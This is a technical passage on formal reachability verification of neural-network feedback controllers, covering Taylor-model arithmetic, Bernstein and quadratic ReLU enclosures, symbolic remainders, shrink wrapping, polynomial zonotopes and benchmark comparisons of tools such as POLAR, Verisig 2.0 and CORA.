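A pair $(p, I)$ is a Taylor model of a function $f$ over a domain $D$ if $f(x) \in p(x) + I$ for every $x \in D$. In reachability analysis, $x$ is the initial state and $f(x)$ is the state the loop reaches from it. A Taylor model therefore gives a separate interval for each initial state, while a box gives one interval for all of them.

Wright and Stark (2020), in *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the rules for calculating with these pairs. Let $(q, J)$ be a model of a second function $g$, let $B(p)$ be an interval that contains all values of $p$ over the domain, and let $k$ be the highest degree allowed. Then

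$$(p, I) + (q, J) = (p + q,\; I + J),$$

$$(p, I)\cdot(q, J) = \big(pq - r,\;\; I\,B(q) + B(p)\,J + IJ + B(r)\big),$$

where $r$ contains the terms of $pq$ with degree above $k$. To compose the functions as $f(g(x))$, the verifier substitutes $(q, J)$ for the variable of $p$, works out the powers and products with these two rules, and adds $I$.

For example, squaring $1 + x + 0.5x^2$ gives $1 + 2x + 2x^2 + x^3 + 0.25x^4$. If the highest degree is 2, the verifier drops $x^3 + 0.25x^4$ and adds a bound on its range to the remainder. This bound is $[-0.001, 0.001025]$ for $x$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, and $[-1, 1.25]$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, so a domain ten times as wide makes the interval added to the remainder about 1,100 times as wide. The second bound is slightly loose because it adds the smallest values of $x^3$ and $0.25x^4$, which occur at different $x$. The actual minimum of the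 sum is $-0.75$.

An existing remainder also grows in the product. On $[-0.1, 0.1]$, the same polynomial with remainder $[-0.0002, 0.0002]$ is a Taylor model of $e^x$. The polynomial is at most 1.105 on this interval, so the terms $I\,B(q) + B(p)\,J$ add about 0.00044 on each side. The square therefore has the remainder $[-0.00144, 0.00147]$, and about 70 percent of it comes from truncation.

### From the initial set through the network and the plant

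Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) used Taylor models of the plant to compute reachable sets of neural feedback loops. Early methods such as ReachNN fitted one polynomial to the whole network from sampled inputs and outputs, which becomes impractical beyond a few inputs. Later tools send the Taylor model through the network layer by layer:

1. Write each initial state variable as $x_i = c_i + r_i s_i$, where $c_i$ is the centre of its range, $r_i$ is half the width, and $s_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The remainder is zero.
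2. Apply the first layer's weights and biases to the polynomials and the remainders.
3. Compute the range of each neuron's input. Over this range, replace the activation function by a polynomial and an interval that bounds its error.
4. Compose this Taylor model with the neuron's input, and repeat from step 2 for the next layer. The output layer gives the control $u$ as a Taylor model in the same variables $s_i$.
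5. Solve $\dot x = f(x, u)$, $\dot u = 0$ over one control period. The solution is a polynomial in the $s_i$ and in the time $\tau$ since the start of the period, plus a remainder.
6. Set $\tau$ to the end of the period and start the next control step.

To solve the differential equation in step 5, tools use Picard iteration, which repeatedly inserts the current approximation into $x(0) + \int f(x, u)\,d\tau$. For the plant $\dot x = -x$ with initial states $x_0$ between $-1$ and 1 and a step of 0.1 seconds, two iterations starting from the constant $x_0$ give $x_0(1 - \tau + \tau^2/2)$. The verifier then tries a remainder, such as $[-0.00019, 0.00019]$, and inserts the whole Taylor model into the integral once more. The new term $x_0\tau^3/6$ contributes at most 0.000167, and the integral of the trial remainder contributes at most 0.000019. Their total, 0.000186, is within the trial remainder,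 which proves that the Taylor model contains the true solution. If the check fails, the verifier tries a wider remainder or a shorter step.

As with star sets, the shared variables $s_i$ keep each control value paired with its state, up to the remainder. Several neural-network verifiers build on Flow\*, a tool for nonlinear plants. Flow\* also includes floating-point rounding errors in the remainders, so its results do not depend on exact arithmetic.

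### Counting the terms

A polynomial in $n$ variables with degree at most $k$ has up to

$$\binom{n+k}{k}$$

terms. For 12 state variables this is 455 terms at degree 3, 1,820 at degree 4 and 125,970 at degree 8. Each state variable has its own polynomial, so the whole set takes up to 21,840 coefficients at degree 4 and about 1.5 million at degree 8. Inside the network, every neuron of the current layer needs a polynomial as well. With two state variables, a polynomial has only 15 terms at degree 4 and 45 at degree 8.

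Multiplying two polynomials with 1,820 terms each involves about 3.3 million pairs of terms, but only 20,475 of these pairs have a combined degree of at most 4. The verifier has to make the remainder cover the products of all the other pairs.

The maximum number of terms in a Taylor model of fixed degree does not depend on the number of control steps, because the variables always describe the initial set. For the earlier six-variable loop with 100 unstable neurons, a zonotope gains 112 generators per step before merging, while a degree-4 Taylor model has at most 210 terms per state variable.

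This limit does not guarantee any precision. After ten steps of the tent map, the state as a function of the initial state oscillates between 0 and 1, with 512 peaks. A polynomial that stays within less than ½ of this function must be above ½ at every peak and below ½ at every low point. It therefore crosses ½ at least 1,024 times, so its degree is at least 1,024. With any lower degree, the best Taylor model is the constant ½ with remainder $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$. This model happens to give the correct reachable set, $[0,1]$, but it loses all information about which initial state leads where.

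The limit also assumes that the loop has no disturbance. If the verifier gives each disturbance its own variable, the polynomial for a plant with 12 state variables and 12 disturbances per step has 612 variables after 50 steps and up to 5.9 billion terms at degree 4. To keep the polynomial small, the verifier has to add the disturbances to the remainder as intervals, which discards their effect on the relations between state variables.

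### Degree, time and small coefficients

A polynomial of higher degree in the initial state can approximate a curved set more closely. Halving the width of the initial set in every direction shrinks the degree-5 terms by a factor of 32, so a degree-4 model of a smooth function is much more precise on small sets. A verifier can therefore divide the initial set instead of raising the degree, but with 12 state variables, halving every side produces 4,096 sets.

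The time variable $\tau$ disappears from the polynomial at the end of each time step, so the degree in time instead affects the computation needed to solve the differential equation and the polynomials stored for times between control updates. For $\dot x = -x$ and a step of 0.1 seconds, raising the time degree from 2 to 4 reduces the first neglected term from 0.00017 to 0.00000008. Shorter steps can give similar precision, but the verifier then has to compute more of them. With 12 state variables, a polynomial can have $1{,}820 \times 5 = 9{,}100$ terms if the degrees in the state and in time are each limited to 4, but at most 2,380 if their combined degree is limited to 4.

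A degree limit removes even large terms above the limit and keeps tiny ones below it. A cutoff removes terms by coefficient size instead, moving every term with a small coefficient into the remainder. After the substitution $x = 0.1s$, the square from the first example becomes

$$1 + 0.2s + 0.02s^2 + 0.001s^3 + 0.000025s^4.$$

With a cutoff of 0.0001, only the last term goes into the remainder, where it adds at most 0.000025. But a cutoff of $10^{-6}$ applied once to a polynomial with 1,820 terms can widen the remainder by up to 0.00182 on each side, and later steps widen it further. The number of terms left after a cutoff depends on the loop, so only the degree limit guarantees a maximum size.

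### Why ReLU neurons are hard

A Taylor expansion works well for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) expand each sigmoid around the centre of its input range and bound the error with Taylor's theorem. Their earlier tool, Verisig, treated the sigmoid as the solution of a differential equation and integrated that equation for every neuron. The expansion made the analysis about ten times as scalable.

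Taylor expansion fails for a ReLU neuron because the function has no derivative at 0 and an expansion around any other point describes only one of its two branches. If the input $z$ lies between $-1$ and 3, the expansion around the centre is $y = z$ at every degree, so its error at $z = -1$ is 1 regardless of the degree.

*POLAR* introduces Bernstein polynomials for this case, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. On an interval $[l, u]$, the Bernstein polynomial of degree $k$ is

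$$p(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} f\!\left(l + \tfrac{i}{k}(u-l)\right)\binom{k}{i}\left(\frac{z-l}{u-l}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{u-z}{u-l}\right)^{k-i}.$$

For a convex function, this polynomial never lies below the function. For an unstable ReLU neuron, the gap is widest at the kink, where it equals $p(0)$. The verifier therefore lowers the polynomial by half this amount and uses the Taylor model

$$\left(p(z) - \tfrac12 p(0),\;\; \left[-\tfrac12 p(0),\, \tfrac12 p(0)\right]\right).$$

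For inputs between $-1$ and 1, the degree-2 Bernstein model of $\max(0, z)$ has polynomial $(z+1)^2/4 - \tfrac18$ and remainder $[-\tfrac18, \tfrac18]$. In the earlier loop $x_{t+1} = x_t - \max(0, x_t)$, the next state is then $-\tfrac14x^2 + \tfrac12x - \tfrac18$ plus this remainder. Its range is $[-1, \tfrac14]$, while the true range is $[-1, 0]$ and the zonotope relaxation gives $[-1, \tfrac12]$. At degree 1, the Bernstein model covers the same parallelogram as the zonotope relaxation.

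Raising the degree helps slowly:

| Degree | Width of the remainder for inputs from −1 to 1 | Terms with 12 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 91 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 455 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1,820 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 125,970 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 30,421,755 |

Halving the remainder requires about four times the degree. Narrowing the input range also helps less than it would for a smooth function, because halving the range only halves the ReLU remainder. However, a narrower range makes more neurons stable.

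The remainder is the smallest possible for the lowered Bernstein polynomial, but other polynomials fit better. On $[-1, 1]$, the polynomial $\tfrac12z^2 + \tfrac12z + \tfrac1{16}$ has a maximum error of $\tfrac1{16}$, half that of the Bernstein model of the same degree.

For other continuous activation functions, the tool estimates the gap from samples. It divides the input range into $m$ parts, takes the largest error at their midpoints, and adds $L(u-l)/m$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the activation function. For the same ReLU neuron, 100 samples give a remainder of $[-0.265, 0.265]$, about twice as wide as the special method's. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *POLAR-Express*, a faster version of the tool, on a loop with three state variables and a network with three layers of 100 ReLU neurons. The special method reduced the run time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds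 and gave tighter sets.

For smooth activation functions, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that gives the smaller remainder after composition. A model that is more precise for the neuron alone can give a looser result when the neuron's input also has a remainder. In the paper's example with two models of the sigmoid, the one with the smaller error before composition gives a remainder of about ±0.047 afterward, compared with ±0.025 for the other. The figure of ±0.047 seems to be a mistake, because applying the rules to the printed polynomials gives about ±0.026, which is only slightly larger than ±0.025.

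### Keeping remainders symbolic

Interval arithmetic encloses the remainder in a new box after each layer. The remainder would therefore grow through the wrapping effect even if every activation function were linear, as the set did in the rotating square example, where the verifier boxed it at every step.

Symbolic remainders avoid this growth by delaying the interval calculation. The verifier multiplies the layers' matrices, keeps the original box, and encloses the result only at the end. To do this, it separates each activation polynomial into its linear part and the rest. The matrix $Q_i$ contains the linear coefficients of layer $i$, and $W_i$ contains the weights. The layer's output is then

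$$q_i(s) + J_i + Q_iW_iJ_{i-1} + \dots + Q_iW_i\cdots Q_1W_1I_1,$$

where $I_1$ is the remainder of the network's input and $J_j$ contains the new error from layer $j$. The verifier keeps the matrix products and the boxes separately. It still has to use intervals for the nonlinear terms, so some wrapping remains.

Storing these matrices makes the representation grow, which Taylor models otherwise avoid. In a network with layers of 64 neurons, a remainder takes 128 numbers, while one matrix can take 4,096. Each new layer also requires multiplying all the stored matrices, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers. At the end of the network, POLAR collapses everything into one interval per control input.

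The technique comes from the analysis of differential equations, where the list gains a matrix and a box at each time step. A matrix times a box is a zonotope with one generator per column. With 12 state variables, the list therefore contains 600 generators after 50 steps. Collapsing the list into a single box is the same as a boxing reduction that keeps none of the old generators.

### Preconditioning

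Preconditioning rotates the coordinates in which the verifier encloses a set in a box, much as principal component analysis does in order reduction. For example, $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_1 - s_2$ describe a diamond of area 8. Its upright bounding box has area 16, but a box rotated by 45 degrees fits it exactly.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0* (2021), choose the rotation from the linear terms, which usually dominate once every variable lies between $-1$ and 1. They split the Taylor model into its constant part $c$, its linear terms with matrix $M$, its higher-order terms $N$ and its remainder $I$. The decomposition $M = QR$ gives a matrix $Q$ with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a triangular matrix $R$. The original model is then the composition

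$$(c + Q,\; 0) \circ (R + Q^\top N,\; Q^\top I).$$

At every layer, the verifier evaluates the activation functions on the left part, which has no remainder, and then inserts the right part. The rotation can widen the remainder slightly, because $Q^\top I$ is generally not a box in the new coordinates.

Flow\* stores the plant's solution in a similar way, as one Taylor model inserted into another. This keeps the calculation precise, but the verifier has to multiply the two out to evaluate the set accurately, which can be slow. Wright and Stark therefore start with a quick interval estimate and multiply the models out only at times when that estimate does not determine whether the property holds.

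### Shrink wrapping

If the remainder becomes a large part of the set, Taylor model arithmetic loses most of its advantage over interval arithmetic. Shrink wrapping replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder, so later steps can track the added states with polynomials.

The usual method enlarges the linear terms until they cover the remainder. If both variables of the diamond have a remainder of $[-0.05, 0.05]$, the complete set has an area of 8.81. Lengthening the two linear terms by 5 percent covers this set and gives an area of 8.82. This is the same idea as Scott's method for zonotopes, and it also works badly if the linear terms are nearly parallel.

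Verisig 2.0 uses a simpler method, which replaces the whole set by its bounding box. For the diamond, this gives an area of 16.81, almost twice as much. Ivanov and colleagues report that this method lost no precision in their first experiments, but it does lose precision for the diamond. The tool applies it only if the remainder exceeds both $10^{-6}$ and 1 percent of the set's range, because frequent wrapping would discard too much of the polynomials.

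After shrink wrapping, the variables describe positions in the new set instead of initial states, so the verifier cannot trace unsafe states back to the initial states that led to them. Shrink wrapping can also increase the number of variables. If only six of 12 state variables vary at the start, a degree-4 polynomial has at most 210 terms, but if all 12 vary in the new box, it can need 1,820.

### What each technique contributed in POLAR

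The most detailed ablation in *POLAR* uses a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. The table gives the width of the altitude's remainder after 50 control steps. The radius is half the width of the initial range of each position and velocity. The last column gives the run time with both techniques. "Failed" means the computation did not reach step 50.

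| Radius | Degree | Plain Taylor models | With Bernstein polynomials | With symbolic remainders | With both | Time with both (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Failed | 0.010 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 | 289 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 | 287 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 | 304 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0078 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 394 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 | 396 |
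| 0.4 | 4 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 0.037 | 1,271 |

Most of the improvement comes from symbolic remainders, which reduce the width by a factor of about five to eight in the rows where plain Taylor models reach step 50. Bernstein polynomials alone reduce it by at most 13 percent in these rows, although they let some difficult cases finish. The tool uses them for less than 10 percent of the neurons, because a Taylor polynomial is usually better for a sigmoid on a small range. This test therefore gives little evidence of their value for ReLU controllers, where a Taylor polynomial is not available.

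The extra techniques do not slow the analysis down overall. At radius 0.2 and degree 4, plain Taylor models take 761 seconds, almost twice as long as the version with both techniques. Tighter sets leave less for the plant analysis to cover, which saves more time than handling the matrices takes.

Raising the degree from 2 to 4 also adds surprisingly little computation time, given that the maximum number of terms in a 12-variable polynomial rises from 91 to 1,820. This may be because the three angles and three rotation rates start at exactly 0 and so contribute no variables. With the remaining six variables, the maximum rises from 28 to 210.

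The size of the initial set matters much more. At degree 4 with both techniques, raising the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the remainder 46 times as wide and the run time more than three times as long. The altitude has to end between 0.94 and 1.06, and at radius 0.4 the remainder alone takes up almost a third of that range.

### Comparisons from 2021 to 2023

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on 17 combinations of plant and controller with smooth activation functions. It proved the property in 16 of them, while the older Verisig proved it in 11. They report that Verisig 2.0 was up to 21 times as fast as Verisig and 268 times as fast as ReachNN\*, an improved version of ReachNN. But Verisig 2.0 ran on 40 processor cores in these comparisons, while Verisig ran on one core and ReachNN\* on a graphics processor. When Verisig 2.0 also ran on one core, the largest speed-ups were 14 and 161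 times. For the smallest mountain-car controller, with two layers of 16 neurons, the older Verisig took 33 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 52.

In the reported experiments, POLAR was on average eight times as fast as the next-fastest tool, and up to 71 times as fast. The 71-fold speedup comes from a comparison with ReachNN\* on a different computer, because ReachNN\* ran out of memory on the original one.

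In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools or combinations of tools. The table gives run times in seconds for four of the larger loops. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are not written in the initial-state variables. JuliaReach converts between Taylor models and zonotopes in every control cycle. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe identify this conversion as a source of lost dependency information.

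| Loop | POLAR-Express, 12 threads | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 2.8 | 1,980 | 3.7 | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 45.5 | Not proved | 33.5 | 37.3 |
| Attitude control | 8.6 | Not proved | 1.9 | 19.9 |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | 529 | Not proved | Unsound result | Not proved |

POLAR-Express was the only tool that settled every case, but CORA was faster on the docking and attitude problems. On the quadrotor, CORA's computed sets did not contain some simulated states, so that result does not count as a proof in the comparison.

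Wang and colleagues chose each tool's settings themselves, and these choices can matter more than the method. In the original POLAR paper, POLAR took 312 seconds on the cruise-control loop, but the single-threaded version of POLAR-Express took 4.5 seconds. The later paper describes the two algorithms as identical for networks without ReLU neurons, and both papers list the same type of processor, so the difference probably comes from the settings or the implementation.

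A comparison by Wang and colleagues isolates the value of keeping the polynomials. They combined Flow\* with α,β-CROWN, a strong method for bounding neural networks, but passed Flow\* only an interval for the control input. This combination failed to settle 27 of 29 cases, all of which POLAR-Express settled. Tight bounds on the controller are therefore not enough if the plant analysis does not track how the control depends on the state.

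### Controllers that solve an optimisation problem

*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) applies these techniques to a controller without a neural network. At each control step, the controller plans several future controls by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce an objective function. It then applies the first control. The verifier treats each adjustment as a step of a second, digital system inside the physical one. For a cart balancing a pole, eight adjustments in each of 50 control steps make 400 digital steps. The formula for one gradient has 31,158 terms in its numerator and 486 in its denominator, and every multiplication can widen the remainder.

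Ordinary box shrink wrapping would discard the relations between all the physical states and planned controls at once. Le and colleagues instead give the remainder of each planned control its own variable. If the remainder of a control is $[a, b]$, they replace it with

$$\frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{b-a}{2}z, \qquad -1 \le z \le 1.$$

This replacement adds no states and leaves the polynomial in the physical variables unchanged, but it makes the representation larger. For a simplified quadcopter with six physical state variables, planning two controls for each of four future steps adds eight variables. At degree 4, this raises the maximum number of terms from 210 to 3,060. The verifier therefore moves every term that contains a digital variable back into the remainder before applying a control to the plant. It also does this before repeated wrapping, so that the variables do not accumulate. The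 planned controls depend on predicted states, and when the remainders of those states grow large, the verifier replaces them with temporary variables too.

Without digital shrink wrapping, the computed sets were too loose for verification. Symbolic remainders made little difference for the quadcopter, but without them, the cart's sets diverged around the point where the cart reversed direction. On one processor core, the full analysis took 4,237 seconds for the quadcopter and 19,570 seconds (almost five and a half hours) for the cart.

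The initial sets were extremely small. For the quadcopter, only the two position coordinates varied, each by 0.00001 in either direction. For the cart, only the position varied, over a range of 0.0001. The polynomials therefore had at most two varying physical variables. The experiments show that Taylor models can pass through hundreds of complicated digital steps, but they do not test larger initial sets, which made the remainders grow quickly in the POLAR experiments.

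## Polynomial zonotopes and curved reachable sets

A Taylor model represents a curved set with a polynomial and a box that bounds the remainder. A polynomial zonotope also has a polynomial part, but stores the remainder as a zonotope. The verifier can therefore rotate or stretch the remainder without enclosing it in a new box, and can reduce its number of generators with the order reduction methods for zonotopes.

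### Dependent and independent generators

Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, define the set as

$$\left\{c + \sum_{i=1}^{h}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{p}\alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)g_i + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\beta_j b_j \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_k, \beta_j \le 1\right\}.$$

Each dependent factor $\alpha_k$ can multiply several generators $g_i$, and column $i$ of the matrix $E$ holds the dependent factors' exponents for $g_i$. Each independent factor $\beta_j$ multiplies only one generator, $b_j$. If every dependent factor also multiplies only one generator, with exponent 1, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

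*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* illustrates the definition with the set of points

$$x_1 = 4 + 2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + 2\alpha_1^3\alpha_2 + \beta_1, \qquad x_2 = 4 + 2\alpha_2 + 2\alpha_1^3\alpha_2.$$

The centre is $(4,4)$. The dependent generators are $(2,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,2)$, and the independent one is $(1,0)$. For a fixed $\alpha_1$, varying $\alpha_2$ traces a line segment. At $\alpha_1 = 1$ the segment is centred at $(6,4)$ with direction $(1,2)+(2,2) = (3,4)$. At $\alpha_1 = -1$ it is centred at $(2,4)$ with direction $(1,2)-(2,2) = (-1,0)$, so it is horizontal. Between these values the segment turns and changes length, which gives the set its curved sides. The factor $\beta_1$ then widens the set by 1 to the left and right. In the drawing, the letter o marks the set, and dots mark the area added if each of the four generators has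 its own factor.

```
 x2
  8 |                        ................ooooooooo
    |                      ................ooooooooo.
  7 |                    ...............ooooooooooo.
    |                  .............ooooooooooooo..
  6 |                ........ooooooooooooooooooo..
    |              ...oooooooooooooooooooooooo...
  5 |            ..oooooooooooooooooooooooooo...
    |          .ooooooooooooooooooooooooooo....
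  4 |        ooooooooooooooooooooooooooooo....
    |       .......ooooooooooooooooooooo....
  3 |      ........oooooooooooooooooooo...
    |     ........ooooooooooooooooooo...
  2 |    ............ooooooooooooooo..
    |   ................oooooooooo..
  1 |  .................ooooooooo.
    | .................oooooooo.
  0 |................ooooooooo
    -2       0       2       4       6       8      10  x1
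```

The polynomial zonotope has an area of about 32.3, while the zonotope with separate factors has an area of 56.

Kochdumper and Althoff's polynomial zonotopes are called "sparse" because they store generators only for the products of factors that occur. An older form stored a generator for every product up to a chosen degree. For the single term $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_{19}\alpha_{20}^{10}$, they say the older form needs 30,045,015 generators. That number covers products up to degree 10, but the term has degree 29, which requires about $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ generators.

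### Compared with Taylor models and unions

A polynomial zonotope can exactly represent the set described by any Taylor model. The polynomial's coefficients become dependent generators, and the remainder box becomes one independent generator per state variable. To convert a polynomial zonotope to a Taylor model, the verifier has to enclose the independent generators in a box or give each one its own variable. A plant that rotates the state therefore causes the wrapping effect in a Taylor model's remainder, but not in a polynomial zonotope, because its generators rotate with the state.

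The verifier also limits the size of the two representations differently. For a polynomial zonotope, it limits the number of generators instead of the degree, so it can keep a term of any degree if its generator is long.

A union of convex pieces can have kinks and separate parts, but a polynomial zonotope is always connected because it is the image of a box under a polynomial map. It can represent any bounded polytope exactly, but not the two segments $(x, |x|)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. If polynomials $p$ and $r$ in the factors produced exactly these points as $(p, r)$, then $r^2 = p^2$ everywhere, so $(r-p)(r+p) = 0$ and one of the brackets must be the zero polynomial. All the points would then lie on a single line. Polynomial zonotopes of any degree therefore almost always over-approximate the reachable sets of systems with ReLU controllers.

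### One layer of the network

The verifier processes the network layer by layer:

1. Apply the weights and biases to the centre and all generators.
2. Compute a range $[l,u]$ for each neuron's input.
3. For each unstable neuron, fit a quadratic $g(z)$ to the activation function on this range.
4. Insert the neuron's input into $g$.
5. Find the smallest and largest values of the misfit $\max(0,z) - g(z)$. Add the midpoint of this interval to the centre and the half-width as a new independent generator.

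For a ReLU neuron, the 2022 paper offers a closed form. It requires $g$ to have value 0 and slope 0 at $l$, and value $u$ at $u$, which gives

$$g(z) = u\left(\frac{z-l}{u-l}\right)^2.$$

On $[-1,1]$ this is $0.25z^2 + 0.5z + 0.25$. The misfit is 0 at both ends and $-0.25$ at the kink, so it lies in $[-0.25, 0]$. POLAR's degree-2 Bernstein polynomial gives the same enclosure on this range.

For the pairs $(x, |x|)$, substituting $y = g(x) + e$ into $|x| = 2y - x$ gives $|x| = 0.5x^2 + 0.5 + 2e$. The enclosure is a curved band between $x^2/2$ and $(x^2+1)/2$. The band is $\tfrac12$ high at every $x$, so its area is 1, the same as the triangle relaxation's and half the zonotope's.

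The band and the triangle have equal area, but which is more useful depends on the property being checked. At $x = 0$, the band extends up only to 0.5, so it excludes the earlier unsafe disc around $(0, 0.7)$, which the triangle contains. But the triangle gives the exact range of $|x| - x$, while the band gives a looser range of $-0.5$ to 2.

Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, give a tighter quadratic. Let $m$ be the larger of $|l|$ and $u$. If $m$ is at most twice the smaller of the two, they enclose the neuron's output in

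$$\frac{z^2}{2m} + \frac z2 + \frac m{16} \pm \frac m{16}.$$

The error is at most three eighths of the zonotope relaxation's. On $[-1,1]$ it is $\pm\tfrac1{16}$, and the band for $(x, |x|)$ lies between $x^2$ and $x^2 + \tfrac14$, with an area of $\tfrac12$.

Quadratics help less when the input range is lopsided around zero. For inputs from $-1$ to 9, the closed form's misfit interval is 1.87 wide, compared with 0.9 for the zonotope relaxation. The 2022 paper therefore also fits quadratics by least squares to ten sample points, and suggests running several methods and keeping the one with the smallest misfit. In its experiments, the closed form usually gave tighter sets for ReLU networks, while least squares usually worked better for sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent.

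The verifier can bound the misfit of a ReLU exactly by checking it at 0, the ends of the input range and the points where the misfit's slope is zero. For smooth functions, it evaluates the misfit at points so close together that the misfit can change by at most 0.001 between them, then widens the bounds by 0.001.

### The range of a curved set is hard to compute

Step 2 requires the smallest and largest values of a polynomial over a box, which would take too long to compute exactly for every neuron. The verifier instead bounds each term separately. A term whose exponents are all even lies between 0 and 1, and any other term lies between $-1$ and 1.

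This shortcut can lose everything the quadratic has gained. In the earlier loop $x_{t+1} = x_t - \max(0, x_t)$ with $x_0 = \alpha$, the closed form gives the same next state as POLAR's degree-2 model,

$$-\tfrac14\alpha^2 + \tfrac12\alpha - \tfrac18 - \tfrac18\beta.$$

The shortcut lets $\alpha^2$ be 0 while $\alpha$ is 1, so it returns $[-1, 0.5]$ instead of $[-1, 0.25]$ and is no tighter than the zonotope relaxation. If the verifier splits the range of $\alpha$ in half and bounds the two parts separately, the upper bound falls to 0.3125. Further splits bring it closer to 0.25, but each split can double the number of parts.

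Checking whether the set meets an unsafe half-space is the same problem, with the half-space's normal vector in place of a neuron's weights. Interval arithmetic, Bernstein polynomials and global optimisation can all provide sound bounds, but they differ in tightness and computation time.

### How fast the terms multiply

Inserting the neuron's input into a quadratic keeps the $h$ dependent terms and adds all their squares and products. There are $h(h+1)/2$ of these, so the layer's output has

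$$h + \frac{h(h+1)}2 = \frac{h(h+3)}2$$

dependent generators. All neurons in a layer have the same products of factors in their inputs, so this count applies to the whole layer.

The $q$ independent generators also produce squares and products with each other, and each one combines with every dependent term. The 2022 method replaces each of these products with a fresh independent factor, because its value always lies between $-1$ and 1. A square $\beta_j^2$ becomes $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_{\text{new}}$. The total is then

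$$q + hq + \frac{q(q+1)}2,$$

plus one for the misfit of each unstable neuron. The replacement loses the relation between each product and its original factors, so the result is an over-approximation even if the quadratic fits perfectly.

Many dependent terms have the same exponents, and the verifier can merge them by adding their generators without changing the set. With two initial factors, the first layer gives terms in $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$, $\alpha_1^2$, $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_2^2$. Each quadratic layer doubles the degree, so after $L$ layers merging leaves at most $\binom{2+2^L}{2} - 1$ dependent terms. The table is for 20 unstable neurons per layer without order reduction, and its last column is also with merging.

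| Quadratic layers | Dependent, not merged | Dependent, merged | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 350 |
| 3 | 230 | 44 | 66,695 |

The number of independent generators grows much faster than the number of merged dependent ones. If the plant is affine and has a single control input, however, the independent generators that the network introduced merge exactly into one after the plant step, as they do for zonotopes. The set must still pass through the hidden layers before this merge, so the paper advises reducing it after each layer of a deep network.

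The dependent terms do not merge in this way. With an affine plant and three quadratic layers, one control step multiplies the degree by 8. Two factors can then give 44 terms after one step, 2,144 after two and 131,840 after three. To continue for 50 steps, a verifier has to discard most of these terms.

### Moving terms into the remainder

Kochdumper and Althoff's order reduction takes the shortest dependent and independent generators, encloses their terms in a zonotope, and reduces that zonotope to one generator per dimension. The new generators are all independent, so the reduction can lose much more accuracy than one would expect from the lengths of the generators it replaces.

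In the set drawn above, the two shortest generators are $(1,0)$, with factor $\beta_1$, and $(2,0)$, with factor $\alpha_1$. Although they are parallel, replacing them with one independent generator $(3,0)$ enlarges the set, because $\alpha_1$ also occurs in the cubic term and the replacement loses this dependence. The area rises from 32.3 to 52, almost as much as for the full zonotope, while the number of generators falls by only one.

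As independent generators accumulate, later quadratic maps also become looser because they do not track products of independent factors. Kochdumper and Althoff's restructuring operation encloses the independent generators in a box and turns the box's generators into dependent ones. The verifier applies it when the box around the independent part exceeds a chosen fraction of the box around the dependent part. Restructuring may enlarge the set slightly, and it adds one factor per state variable. With four factors instead of two, three quadratic layers can produce 494 merged terms instead of 44.

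### Lowering exponents

Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications*, reduce the loss by first making similar terms equal. On $[-1,1]$, nearby powers of the same factor have similar values if both exponents are odd or both are even. For example, $\alpha^7$ and $\alpha^5$ differ by at most about 0.12, and $\alpha^3$ and $\alpha$ by at most about 0.38. The verifier can replace one power with the other and cover the difference with an independent generator.

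Their first example is

$$\begin{bmatrix}2\\2\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}1\\2\end{bmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2^4 + \begin{bmatrix}-1\\3\end{bmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2^2.$$

The two terms nearly cancel in the first coordinate, which stays between 1.75 and 2.25. Enclosing the terms separately in a zonotope widens that range to between 0 and 4 and gives an area of 20, while the true area is about 1.7. Replacing $\alpha_2^4$ with $\alpha_2^2$ introduces an error of at most 0.25. The two generators then sum to $(0,5)$, and the error adds the independent generator $(0.25, 0.5)$. The resulting set has an area of 5 and the correct range in the first coordinate.

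A greedy algorithm applies this to the whole set. It links terms that differ in only one exponent, keeps the link with the smallest error for each term, and merges the terms that are still linked. A threshold prevents it from lowering small exponents, where the error is larger. Comparing all pairs of terms takes time proportional to $h^2p$.

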